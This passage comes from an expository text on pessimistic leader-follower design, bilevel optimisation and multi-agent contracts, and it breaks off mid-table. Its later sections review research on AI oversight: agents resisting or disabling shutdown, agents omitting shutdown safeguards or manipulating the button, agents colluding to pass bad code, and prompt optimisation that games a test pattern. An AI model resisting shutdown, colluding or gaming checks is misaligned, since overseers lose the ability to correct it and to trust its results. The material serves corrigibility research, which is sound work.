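She could also give both tasks to one agent. He would compare doing both, at a cost of 2, with doing neither, and would work for 8/3.

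| Arrangement | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once, optimistic assumption | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Both choose at once, public bonuses, effort the only equilibrium | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| The same with private bonuses | 2.67 and 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Second agent sees what the first did | 1.33 and 2 | 3.33 |
| One agent does both tasks | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The totals are lower limits, since the overseer has to pay slightly more to break the remaining ties. The last two arrangements cost less than even the optimist pays when two agents choose at once, so changing what the agents can see may save more than fine-tuning their bonuses.

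### Schemes for several followers

The same problem arises when the overseer commits to probabilities for its actions instead of bonuses. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies a leader who announces such probabilities and followers who then play an equilibrium without randomising.

In one of their examples, the leader plays her second action with probability ρ. The two followers always have an equilibrium that gives her 5 + 5ρ. Once ρ reaches 1/2, they also have one that gives her only 1. An optimistic leader sets ρ at 1 and expects 10. A pessimistic leader wants ρ as close to 1/2 as possible without reaching it, so she can approach 7.5 but has no best scheme. At the optimist's choice of ρ, both equilibria are strict: each follower would lose by deviating from either one. No small adjustment protects the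 optimist, who may get 1 instead of 10.

As in the security games, adjusting the optimistic scheme can be worse than designing a new one. In another example from Coniglio and colleagues, with one parameter set to 100, the optimist expects 200 from an equilibrium that exists only when she plays her two actions with equal probability. If she changes the probabilities slightly, she gets about 50, while a very different scheme guarantees her 100. They show that these differences can be arbitrarily large.

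The optimistic scheme is easy to compute. As with a contract for one agent, the leader solves a linear program for each reply she might want. A reply is now a combination of follower actions, so two followers with ten actions each require 100 programs.

A pessimist must also ensure that every other combination of the followers' actions either leaves her with enough or is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one follower would gain by switching to another action. Coniglio and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard with only two followers, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. With three followers, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a payoff within any polynomial factor of the best.

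Their proof for two followers uses a game in which the leader has *r* actions, and each one that she plays often enough creates a separate equilibrium for the followers. She can produce any combination of these equilibria, which gives more than a million combinations with 20 actions. Some pairs of actions leave her much worse off if she plays both often enough. Finding her best scheme then amounts to finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, which is a well-known hard problem.

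These results depend on followers who don't randomise. If they can, the optimistic problem is NP-hard too.

### When commitment hurts the leader

With one agent, even a pessimistic overseer does at least as well by committing to a strategy first as by moving at the same time as the agent, as long as the payoffs contain no exact coincidences. Von Stengel and Zamir found that with several agents, committing first can leave the overseer worse off.

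Suppose two thieves must meet at the north or south gate of a site to carry off a safe, and the owner has only one guard, who can watch one gate. She loses 1 if the thieves choose the same gate and the guard is at the other. If the thieves and the owner choose at the same time, one equilibrium is for each of them to pick a gate at random with equal probability. The thieves then meet half the time, and the gate is unguarded in half of those cases, so the owner's expected loss is 1/4. In the only other equilibria, both thieves go to a gate that is certain to be guarded, and she loses nothing.

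If she commits to guarding each gate half the time, the thieves can both go north. Neither gains by going south alone, so this is an equilibrium, and her expected loss is 1/2. Any other odds leave one gate guarded less than half the time, and the thieves can both go there. The best guarantee she can get by committing is therefore a loss of 1/2, twice her worst equilibrium loss without commitment. Committing makes it safe for the thieves to coordinate, because otherwise she would guard the north gate as soon as they were sure to go there.

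### A contract that works in every equilibrium

In *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) look for contracts that give the overseer a reasonable payoff in every equilibrium. The overseer pays each agent a fixed share of the reward the team produces, and each agent can take any combination of his available actions.

They use a broad type of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would do better on average by always taking one fixed set of actions instead. The agents' joint behaviour may be random and coordinated. Common learning procedures lead to such equilibria in the long run, so a guarantee for all of these equilibria doesn't require the agents to work one out in advance.

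Their robustness theorem applies when rewards are submodular, meaning that an action adds less when the team is already doing more. The overseer starts from a contract with one good equilibrium. In the central step of the proof, she multiplies every agent's share by a number γ above 1 and adds a tiny amount. Every coarse correlated equilibrium of the new contract then produces at least

½(1 − 1/γ)

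of the reward in the original equilibrium.

Suppose the original equilibrium produces 100 and the agents' shares add up to 30%, so the overseer keeps 70. If she doubles the shares, the reward is at least 25 in every equilibrium. She keeps 40% of it, so she gets at least about 10, a seventh of what she had hoped for, and may get much more. Doubling would leave her nothing if the shares already added up to 50%, so the full theorem needs a more careful construction. The theorem guarantees her a constant fraction of the original payoff, however many agents there are.

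The lifting theorem compares the best outcomes under different kinds of equilibrium. If a contract gives the overseer some payoff in a coarse correlated equilibrium, another contract has an equilibrium without randomising that gives her at least a constant fraction of that payoff, and the proof establishes a fraction of 1/112. The theorem also covers a wider class of rewards called XOS, in which the reward is the highest of several simple sums. For that class, Dütting and colleagues report that no contract can always guarantee a constant fraction in the worst equilibrium.

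The robustness theorem doesn't cover Winter's projects, where each agent's effort adds more when the others work. With ten agents, even if each bonus were doubled from 2 to 4, it would still be an equilibrium for everyone to shirk, and the project would then succeed about one time in a thousand. Submodular rewards prevent this kind of failure because an agent's effort adds most when everyone else is idle.

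Uncertainty about output can also lead a team to exert no effort. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) considers agents who know the average output from each combination of efforts but not how output varies around that average. If every agent's effort is essential and at least one contract is not a fixed payment plus a share of output, zero effort is the only equilibrium that holds however output varies.

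### Teams of AI agents

Software that divides a job among several language models has a similar structure. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) describe a supervisor agent that hands subtasks to other agents and combines their results. The supervisor may not see what each agent read or how it reasoned, and the agents may have goals of their own. Rauba and colleagues therefore recommend the economists' tools of monitoring, screening and incentives.

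Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how language models behave in such a team. Two agents must each choose from a set of options. One option in each set is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or skip the question and lose 0.10 to look up the other agent's unsafe option and post a warning. Each agent gets 0.15 if its own final choice is correct and another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly.

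If agents choose correctly only when warned, the payoffs to one agent are:

| | Other agent looks up the danger | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the danger | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

As in Winter's project, joint effort and joint neglect are both equilibria. Joint effort is no longer an equilibrium if looking up the danger costs more than 0.15, although both agents would be better off with it as long as the cost is below 0.30.

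The models behaved very differently under the same payoffs. At a cost of 0.15, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the danger 98.9% of the time, while Fable 5 did so only 5.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol still looked it up 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, where each agent would have gained by stopping. An optimistic overseer would have been right about GPT-5.6 Sol but badly wrong about Fable 5.

Testing an agent on its own may not reveal which assumption is safer. Malenfant also paired each model with a scripted partner, so that the model's lookup was certain to make the team succeed. Fable 5, which neglected its partner in the full game, looked up the danger for the scripted partner in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so would lower its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

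Rewarding the team's result may also fail to produce the effort the overseer wants. When Malenfant used an automatic procedure to improve the prompts of Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the test, where the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%.

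Bonus size may matter less for AI teams than for human teams. If a bonus is a training score rather than money, the overseer may not mind offering each agent more than 4, so that each has a reason to work whatever the others do. She can also let later agents see what earlier ones did, or give complementary tasks to a single agent. Private bonuses are less promising because they require that agents sharing a workspace cannot show each other their instructions.

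Whether she should let the agents coordinate depends on what they would agree to do. Two agents who both gain from a successful project can use a conversation to agree to work instead of both shirking. But if a coding agent and a reviewing agent both earn a reward whenever code passes review, they are more like the two thieves, and a conversation could help them agree to let bad code through.

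## Computing a pessimistic design

Finding a pessimist's best scheme was NP-hard with two agents, but with one agent who has a finite list of actions, it takes only about twice as much computation as finding the optimist's.

### Two linear programs for each action

An optimistic overseer can solve one linear program for each of the agent's actions, as she would for a contract. The program for action *a* maximises U(x, a) over the schemes x to which *a* is a best reply, and the highest of these maxima is H. Gan and colleagues credit Conitzer and Sandholm with starting the theory of such computations.

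A pessimist solves a second linear program for each action to find its largest margin, and discards the actions that aren't inducible, as in the security games. L is the highest payoff among the remaining actions. The inspection and translation games each have two agent actions, so each game needs four programs.

| Game | Agent's action | Largest margin | Overseer's best payoff from it |
|---|---|---|---|
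| Inspection | comply | 9 | −0.1 |
| Inspection | cheat | 1 | −9.6 |
| Translation | careful | 0 | 9 |
| Translation | careless | 1 | 5 |

The inspector keeps both actions, so H and L are both −0.1. The client has to cross off careful work, so H is 9 but L is only 5.

When several actions are identical for the agent, a designer who assumes he will choose the worst one for her still needs only a linear program. She adds a variable *t*, requires it to be no higher than her payoff from any of those actions, and maximises *t*. For the manager whose driver doesn't care which door he uses, *t* can't exceed 4*s* or 4(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability that the helper is at the north door. The highest possible *t* is 2, at *s* = 1/2.

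The programs return the limiting scheme, which for the inspector is 10%. To get a scheme she can announce, she solves the first program again with a required margin of δ, and δ = 0.1 gives 11%. In a larger game she should repeat this for every action she kept, because the action that was best without a margin may not be best with one. A δ well above the software's tolerance also prevents rounding errors from removing the agent's incentive.

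### The third level

This method solves a program for each of the agent's actions, so it requires a list of them. If an agent sets 20 quantities between 0 and 1 and his payoff is linear in them, he always has a best reply that sets each quantity to 0 or 1. That still leaves more than a million combinations, and with 100 quantities there are far too many to solve a program for each.

Bilevel methods avoid the list by using the conditions that a best reply must satisfy. This suits the optimist, who can choose the scheme and the reply together, as long as the reply is optimal for the agent. A pessimist can't merge the two choices, because she wants the best scheme for herself but must assume the worst of the agent's best replies. Her problem therefore has three levels. The agent's optimisation determines the set of best replies, a search within that set finds the one that is worst for her, and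 she chooses the scheme that makes this worst case as good as possible.

A solver would also recommend a scheme that leaves the agent with no feasible action. Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization* that there is no worst reply to such a scheme. By mathematical convention, its worst-case cost is then minus infinity, which is lower than that of any scheme the agent can respond to. They therefore require every permitted scheme to leave the agent a best reply.

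### Turning a pessimistic problem into an optimistic one

In 2020, Bo Zeng, an industrial engineer, showed how to remove the third level. The overseer chooses a benchmark reply *z* along with her scheme. A hostile double of the agent then picks the reply that is worst for her, but only from replies that give the agent at least as much as *z* does:

L = sup over x and z of [ min of U(x, a) over all a with V(x, a) ≥ V(x, z) ]

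If *z* is a best reply, the double can choose only from the agent's best replies, which is the pessimistic assumption. The overseer never gains by picking a poorer benchmark, because it would give the double more replies to choose from. At an inspection rate of 11%, for example, the inspectee gets 0 from complying and −0.1 from cheating. If the inspector's benchmark is compliance, the double has to comply and the inspector gets −0.11. If her benchmark is cheating, the double can cheat and she gets −9.56.

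The new problem has only two levels, and how the double breaks ties doesn't matter, because all the replies that are worst for the overseer give her the same payoff. She can therefore safely treat the problem as an optimistic one and use the methods developed for those. If the original problem has no best scheme, neither does the new one. At exactly 10%, for example, the double can still cheat on whichever benchmark the inspector picks.

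### Constraints that depend on the agent

Sometimes the agent's choice affects whether the overseer's scheme is permissible. Suppose the contractor who divides his hours between two tasks needs a machine for the first task, and the machine is available for only 4 hours. An optimistic client can allow him 12 hours in total, assuming he will spend no more than 4 on that task, but a pessimistic client can allow only 4, because he might spend them all on it. A rule that binds the overseer but involves the agent's choice, such as this limit on machine time, is called a coupling constraint.

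Zeng's method already covered such constraints, with one double for each. Each double chooses the best reply that comes closest to breaking its constraint. If the second task needs a van that is free for 7 hours, a second double puts all the contractor's hours into that task. The doubles don't affect one another, so their objectives can be summed in a single lower-level problem.

Henke and colleagues go further and remove the coupling constraints. They add a variable to the lower level that measures how much the reply breaks a constraint, and penalize the overseer for each unit. If the penalty is high enough, she never chooses a scheme that breaks a constraint, and they report that a sufficient penalty can be computed quickly. They also convert optimistic problems into pessimistic ones. With or without coupling constraints, a pessimistic linear problem therefore has the same best schemes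 as some optimistic linear problem that isn't much larger.

This result shows that linear pessimistic problems with coupling constraints aren't much harder than the rest, although many researchers had believed that such constraints made pessimistic problems much harder. None of these linear problems is easy in the worst case, because even the optimistic ones are NP-complete. The equivalence holds for globally best schemes, and only where the scheme limits what the agent can do without changing how he ranks his options, so it covers the contractor's hours but not an inspection rate.

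### Putting a price on the agent's loss

Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, use duality to reduce the three levels to one. The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem that, under suitable conditions, has the same value. The pessimist's search for the worst reply is a minimisation, so she can replace it with its dual and merge the resulting maximisation with her own choice of scheme. This doesn't help an optimist, because her search for the most favourable reply is already a maximisation and its dual would be a minimisation.

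The dual replaces the condition that the agent reply optimally with a price *w* on each unit of payoff he gives up. In the inspection game, for rates of 10% or more, the inspector chooses *p* and *w* together to maximise the smaller of

−*p* and −10 + 4*p* + *w*(10*p* − 1)

The first is her payoff if he complies. The second is her payoff if he cheats, plus *w* times what he loses by cheating. To secure −*p*, she must set *w* to at least the harm his cheating does her, divided by his loss.

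| Inspection rate | His loss from cheating | Lowest *w* that secures −*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.1 | 94.5 |
| 10.1% | 0.01 | 949.5 |
| 10.01% | 0.001 | 9,499.5 |
| 10% | 0 | none |

Stein and Zemkoho prove that a globally best solution of the new problem gives a globally best pessimistic scheme, and vice versa. The result requires the agent's payoff to be concave in his action and the overseer's to be convex in it, so that a locally best reply for the agent is also globally best, and a best reply that is locally worst for the overseer is also globally worst. The agent's options must also form a convex set, and some technical conditions must hold. The inspection game qualifies if the inspectee chooses a probability of cheating.

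If no best scheme exists, the new problem has no solution either. In an example from Stein and Zemkoho, the price has to grow without bound, as it does here. Their test software puts artificial limits on unbounded variables and raises a limit whenever the solution comes close to it. In the inspection game, a limit of 94.5 on *w* would produce a rate of 11%, and each increase would move the rate closer to 10%, so the limit determines the inspectee's margin.

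Even when a best scheme exists, it may be hard to find. The new problem is usually non-convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum. Stein and Zemkoho also prove that every candidate solution violates a standard second-order condition that many fast solvers rely on, and they recommend methods that use only first derivatives.

They tested the approach on six small problems with known answers, using a search method that can't certify that it has found the global optimum. It found the right scheme in all six, in about a second on average. The same search solved four of the six with a version of Zeng's reformulation, and three with a larger reformulation, which took nearly eight seconds on average. These problems are too small to show how the methods compare on realistic ones, but the results support Stein and Zemkoho's suggestion that, where a best pessimistic scheme exists, computing it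 may be no harder than computing an optimistic one.

### Gradient methods

Machine learning problems can have millions of variables, and the usual method is to take many small steps in the direction that improves the objective fastest. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, designed a method of this kind, called SiPBA, for the pessimistic problem. It starts from Zeng's reformulation, but lets the double choose any reply and adds a penalty of ρ for each unit by which the reply falls short of the benchmark. Small extra terms smooth out the jumps in the overseer's payoff. Each round takes one step for the scheme, one for the double's reply and one for the benchmark, so the algorithm never has to solve the agent's problem completely.

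The penalty ρ works like the price *w*, except that the programmer sets it. Leaving aside the smoothing terms, a penalty of 94.5 makes 11% the inspector's best rate. At that rate, the inspectee would have to give up 0.1 of his own payoff to lower hers by a further 9.45. She is therefore safe unless he would give up one unit of his payoff to lower hers by 94.5, which is the size of the penalty.

SiPBA raises ρ as it runs, which makes the approximation more accurate but shrinks the margin. Cao and colleagues prove that the best schemes for the smoothed problems approach a best pessimistic scheme if the overseer's worst-case payoff never drops suddenly at a limit. In the inspection game that payoff does drop suddenly, and the rate would approach 10%. Stein and Zemkoho warn that smoothing methods in general can converge to a scheme that is best only for an optimist. An overseer who wants a margin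 should therefore stop raising ρ at a value she chooses.

SiPBA guarantees only that some of the schemes it passes through come close to a point where no small change brings a clear improvement, which need not be the global optimum. The guarantee also requires the agent's payoff to be concave in his action and the overseer's payoff to be strongly convex in it, meaning that it curves upward at no less than some fixed rate.

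Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, relax the second requirement to ordinary convexity. This admits payoffs linear in the agent's action, such as the inspector's expected payoff when the inspectee randomises. They also add a version that estimates gradients from random samples, as is done when training most neural networks. Under further conditions, some of the schemes converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a local optimum of the original problem. One condition is that the best-reply set is lower semicontinuous at that point, which again rules out a tie like the inspector's.

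### Tests on larger problems

SiPBA reached the required accuracy in all ten runs on an artificial problem with 100 variables for each side, taking about 1 second on average. The most reliable earlier method also succeeded every time but took 87 seconds, and two methods based on relaxing the agent's optimality conditions each succeeded once.

Cao and colleagues also trained spam filters against a model of a spammer who rewrites messages to get past them. They trained on one collection of emails and tested on four. With the same type of loss function, average accuracy compared with an ordinary filter was:

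| Training collection | Ordinary filter | Pessimistic filter |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| TREC 2007 | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Enron | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| LingSpam | 57.1% | 75.0% |

The ordinary filter was trained as if spammers never adapt. The pessimistic filter's gains may therefore come from anticipating adaptation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pessimism about how spammers break ties.

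One test did use a neural network, a small image classifier from the 1990s called LeNet-5. The network learned to extract features from pictures, and a final linear layer learned to classify them. The network was the overseer's scheme and the linear layer was the agent's reply. On two standard image datasets, SiPBA achieved higher accuracy than three methods based on the optimistic assumption. But the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to this test, because it requires the overseer's payoff to be convex in the layer's weights, and here the payoff was concave.

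The theory allows the overseer's payoff to be non-convex in her own scheme, so in principle the scheme can be a neural network if the payoffs are smooth enough. But the theory also requires the agent's objective to be concave, and a neural network's training objective isn't concave in its weights. None of these methods therefore has a guarantee when the agent is a neural network that learns in response to the scheme. The published tests are also far smaller in scale than current language models.

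### The cost of planning for near-best replies

The overseer's problem is harder if she allows for near-best replies, even when the agent has finitely many actions, because she has to decide which actions to leave within δ of the agent's best payoff.

If she guesses this set and the agent's best action, a linear program can find the best scheme for that guess. It requires every action outside the set to be at least δ worse for the agent than the best one, and maximises the lowest payoff she could get from an action inside it. To be sure of finding the best robust scheme, she can try every guess. With *n* agent actions there are *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ guesses, which is 5,120 for ten actions and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for 50. A computer that solved a million programs a second would need almost 900 years to try every guess for 50 actions.

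The number of guesses depends only on how many actions the agent has. An overseer with thousands of possible patrols can still compute a robust scheme exactly if the agent has few actions, because each extra patrol adds only one variable to each program.

Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no method can avoid this kind of growth entirely. For any fixed δ above zero, it is NP-hard to compute even an approximately best robust scheme in time polynomial in the size of the game and the accuracy required. They prove this by building games in which finding such a scheme would solve a known hard problem, that of deciding whether some of many given groups of three items together contain every item exactly once.

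They also give an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed accuracy, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Choosing with equal odds from a fairly short list of the overseer's actions, with repeats allowed, can closely approximate any mixed scheme, so the algorithm tries all such lists. Two schemes with almost the same payoffs can still have different near-best replies, so it also has to search around each list for a nearby scheme that leads to better replies.

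The improvement is mainly theoretical. With 100 actions on each side and payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard argument requires lists of about 300 entries to keep every payoff within 0.1 of its true value. There are more than 10⁹⁰ such lists. Gan and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed accuracy.

### An agent with very many possible actions

An overseer who can't find the best robust scheme may still be able to find a safe one. She can make one intended action better for the agent than every alternative by at least δ, which takes one linear program per action instead of one for every possible set of actions. If δ is below the inducibility gap Δ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, her guarantee is at most δ/Δ below H. A scheme that tolerates some harmless alternatives may do better, but only slightly if δ is small.

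This shortcut still requires a complete list of actions. The list is sometimes unnecessary when the problem has special structure, such as when the agent sets quantities and the payoffs have the right curvature. For the payment contracts studied by Bacchiocchi and colleagues, ranking actions by surplus avoided the exponential search, but the overseer still had to know every action.

Otherwise she can start with the actions she knows, compute a scheme, search for the alternative that would tempt the agent most, add it to the list and compute again. Suppose the inspector has chosen an inspection rate of 11% and then discovers a form of cheating that inspections catch only half the time. It gives the inspectee a payoff of 1 − 5*p*, or 0.45 at her current rate, so he would strictly prefer it to compliance. To restore a margin of 0.1, she has to double her rate to 22%. Her original margin protected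 her against small errors about the actions on her list, but not against an action she had left out.

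## AI oversight schemes in which indifference decides the outcome

A developer who oversees an AI system can partly shape how it chooses when its main objective ranks two actions equally, whereas an inspector cannot change an inspectee's character. Several proposals for keeping AI systems under human control depend on how a system chooses in such cases, especially when it has nothing to gain or lose by being switched off.

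### Three ways an AI agent might settle a tie

Suppose the inspectee is an AI agent and the overseer inspects exactly 10% of the time, so the agent gets the same payoff from cheating as from complying. A helpful agent has a secondary aim of serving the overseer, so it complies and the optimistic scheme is safe. A hostile agent has a secondary aim opposed to the overseer's, so it cheats. An arbitrary agent chooses based on something neither party cares about, such as which option comes first in its instructions. Only the hostile agent matches the pessimistic assumption exactly. With an arbitrary agent, the overseer gets at least the pessimistic payoff and may get more.

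An agent may also give its secondary aim some weight when there is no tie. If a hostile agent gains 0.01 for each unit the overseer loses, it gains 0.095 by cheating at an inspection rate of 10%, and it keeps cheating until the rate reaches about 10.95%. A rate of 10.1% would break the tie without deterring this agent, but 11% would deter it. A helpful agent that gives the overseer's losses the same weight would comply even at rates slightly below 10%.

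The overseer can test an arbitrary agent, for example by swapping the order of the options, and then use the version that leads it to comply. But a new model version or new instructions may reverse its choice. Copies of one model may also settle a tie in the same way, so a thousand indifferent copies could all cheat, whereas a thousand indifferent people would probably split between cheating and complying. If the overseer can easily break the tie, she doesn't need to know which kind of agent she has. Otherwise, as with the translator who was at best indifferent about being careful, she needs evidence of how often the agent chooses well under the conditions in which she will use it.

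### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it act or switches it off. The robot aims to maximize the human's payoff but is unsure what that payoff is.

Suppose the action is worth +2 or −1 to the human with equal odds, and the human knows which.

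| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +2 | If it is worth −1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting is better by 0.5, because half the time the human prevents a loss of 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

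If the robot is sure that the action is worth +2, it gets 2 whether it waits or acts immediately. By the theorem, waiting is still optimal, but so is disabling the off switch. An optimistic designer can assume that the robot waits. If waiting lowers the payoff by even 0.001, however, the robot strictly prefers to act immediately.

The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it assigns the good case a probability *q* of at least one third, it expects 3*q* − 1 from acting and 2*q* from waiting. Waiting is therefore better by 1 − *q*, which is 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. Learning what people want makes the robot more useful but also gives it less reason to leave its off switch alone.

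Human error can reverse the preference. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability in both cases. At even odds, the robot waits only if that probability is below one third. At 99% confidence, it waits only if the human errs less than about once in 200 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off. In their example, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

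In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

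Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They point out that the approach requires a robot that already aims to maximise its user's payoff, which seems to require solving the alignment problem. This is a problem because an off switch is most valuable when alignment has failed.

### Making the agent indifferent to shutdown

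*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent with a fixed goal of its own resists shutdown whenever it expects strictly more from continuing. One response is to make shutdown and continuing worth the same to the agent. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong looked for a way to remove its incentive to do so.

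*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyzes an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. Suppose the agent gets 10 from normal work and a fixed reward for shutting down after a press, and the chance of a press is one half. If the reward is 8, the agent gains 1 by making sure that nobody presses the button, and if the reward is 12, it gains 1 by making sure that somebody does. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the required reward changes whenever the agent's expected payoff from normal work changes.

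The reward therefore has to adjust. Let U_N be the agent's payoff from normal work, let U_S be a payoff for shutting down properly, and let *a* be its first action. After a press, the agent receives U_S + *f*(*a*), where

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*]

Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same payoff whether or not somebody presses the button. It ranks its first actions by how well its work would go if nobody pressed the button, so it gives up nothing to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, *f*(*a*) is fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down.

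This leaves open what the agent does when interference takes no extra work. Suppose a robot can store its materials in either of two equally convenient places, one of which blocks the corridor to the button. The adjusted payoff is the same for both. A helpful robot keeps the corridor clear, a hostile one blocks it, and an arbitrary one might do either. If blocking the corridor took slightly more work, every robot with this payoff would keep it clear.

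The same small loss works against the overseer when the shutdown button needs upkeep. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the agent would lose 0.01 in utility from its work by making the machines obey the shutdown command, and U_S falls by 1,000 if they keep running after someone presses the button. The agent leaves the safeguard out, because *f*(*a*) compensates it for the 1,000. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does this however small its loss and however large the harm. The agent isn't indifferent here, so breaking ties in the overseer's favour wouldn't change its choice.

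Their other criticism is that the agent may want to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the toss. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected payoff given no press is 10. The formula also gives it 10 after a press, so it expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. In a more harmful case, an agent that couldn't reach its button might plan to do damage after bad luck so that people would press the button.

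Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They considered upkeep harder to solve, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. They also could not simply require the agent to protect its button above all else, because it might then use enormous resources checking the button repeatedly.

Instead of adjusting the agent's payoff, the later paper *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving the agent the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. Such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but the proposal's defenders consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues did. Thornley and colleagues reply that the agent might misbehave on purpose, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could turn it on again.

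In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether preferences formed before a shutdown request predict what an agent will do after one. Thorstad's dog, for example, prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop can also be evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects requests isn't indifferent between obeying and ignoring them. This argument works for an agent that gives some weight to human wishes, but utility indifference was meant for agents that might give them none.

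### Agents that choose run lengths at random

A small change in value can end ordinary indifference. If shutdown and work are both worth 10 to an agent, it has a reason to resist shutdown as soon as work is worth 10.01. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a lack of preference that survives such changes. A run is everything the agent does before shutdown. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but never between runs of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so the agent prefers one run to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

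For example, the agent picks at random between a short run that earns 2 coins and a long run that earns 3. It still does so if the long run earns 4, even though it always chooses a long run that earns 4 over one that earns 3. No single score for each run can describe these choices. In earlier examples, ties that no small change could break were bad for the pessimist, but here the designer trains the agent to settle them at random.

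Suppose an agent has no preference between short and long runs. Outside training, its actions usually affect the chances of each without fixing the length. Thornley and colleagues argue that the agent would then compare actions separately for each length and refuse to give up anything for better odds of a long run. On this argument, if blocking its shutdown button required a small sacrifice, the agent would leave the button alone rather than choose at random whether to resist.

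| | Score in a short run | Score in a long run | Chance of a long run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 |
| Blocks the button | 1.9 | 9.9 | 90% | 9.1 |

An agent that maximises its average score blocks the button, but the trained agent should leave it alone because blocking lowers its score in a run of either length. This argument assumes that resistance always lowers the score. If blocking left the score unchanged, blocking and not blocking would tie at each length, and the agent might block the button at random. As with utility indifference, the overseer needs to ensure that interference lowers the agent's score at least slightly.

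To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues put it through a series of runs in the same setting and reduce its reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. They multiply the reward by 0.9 raised to the power *N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*, where *N* is the number of times it has chosen that length before, *i* is the number of the current run and *k* is the number of possible lengths. If there are two lengths and the agent has made two long runs, a third long run earns 0.9 times the basic reward and a short run earns about 1.11 times. The basic reward is the share the agent collects of the coins available at the chosen length, so a long run doesn't earn a higher reward merely because it offers more coins. The agent can't tell how many runs it has made, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as many coins as it can.

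### Experiments with random choice

Thornley and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid where a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a delay button. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for an agent that chose each length with equal probability. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and averaged 0.20, while those with the new reward averaged 0.99. Usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collected given its chosen length, was 0.94 for agents with the ordinary reward and 0.90 for those with the new one.

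*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) extended the method to neural networks. In unfamiliar grids, the agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality and collected 11% or 18% more of the available coins than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also trained two small language models on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs and tested them on 500 new ones. They used another 500 questions of a kind absent from training. In these, as in the blocking example, influencing the time of shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score for each run length.

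| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
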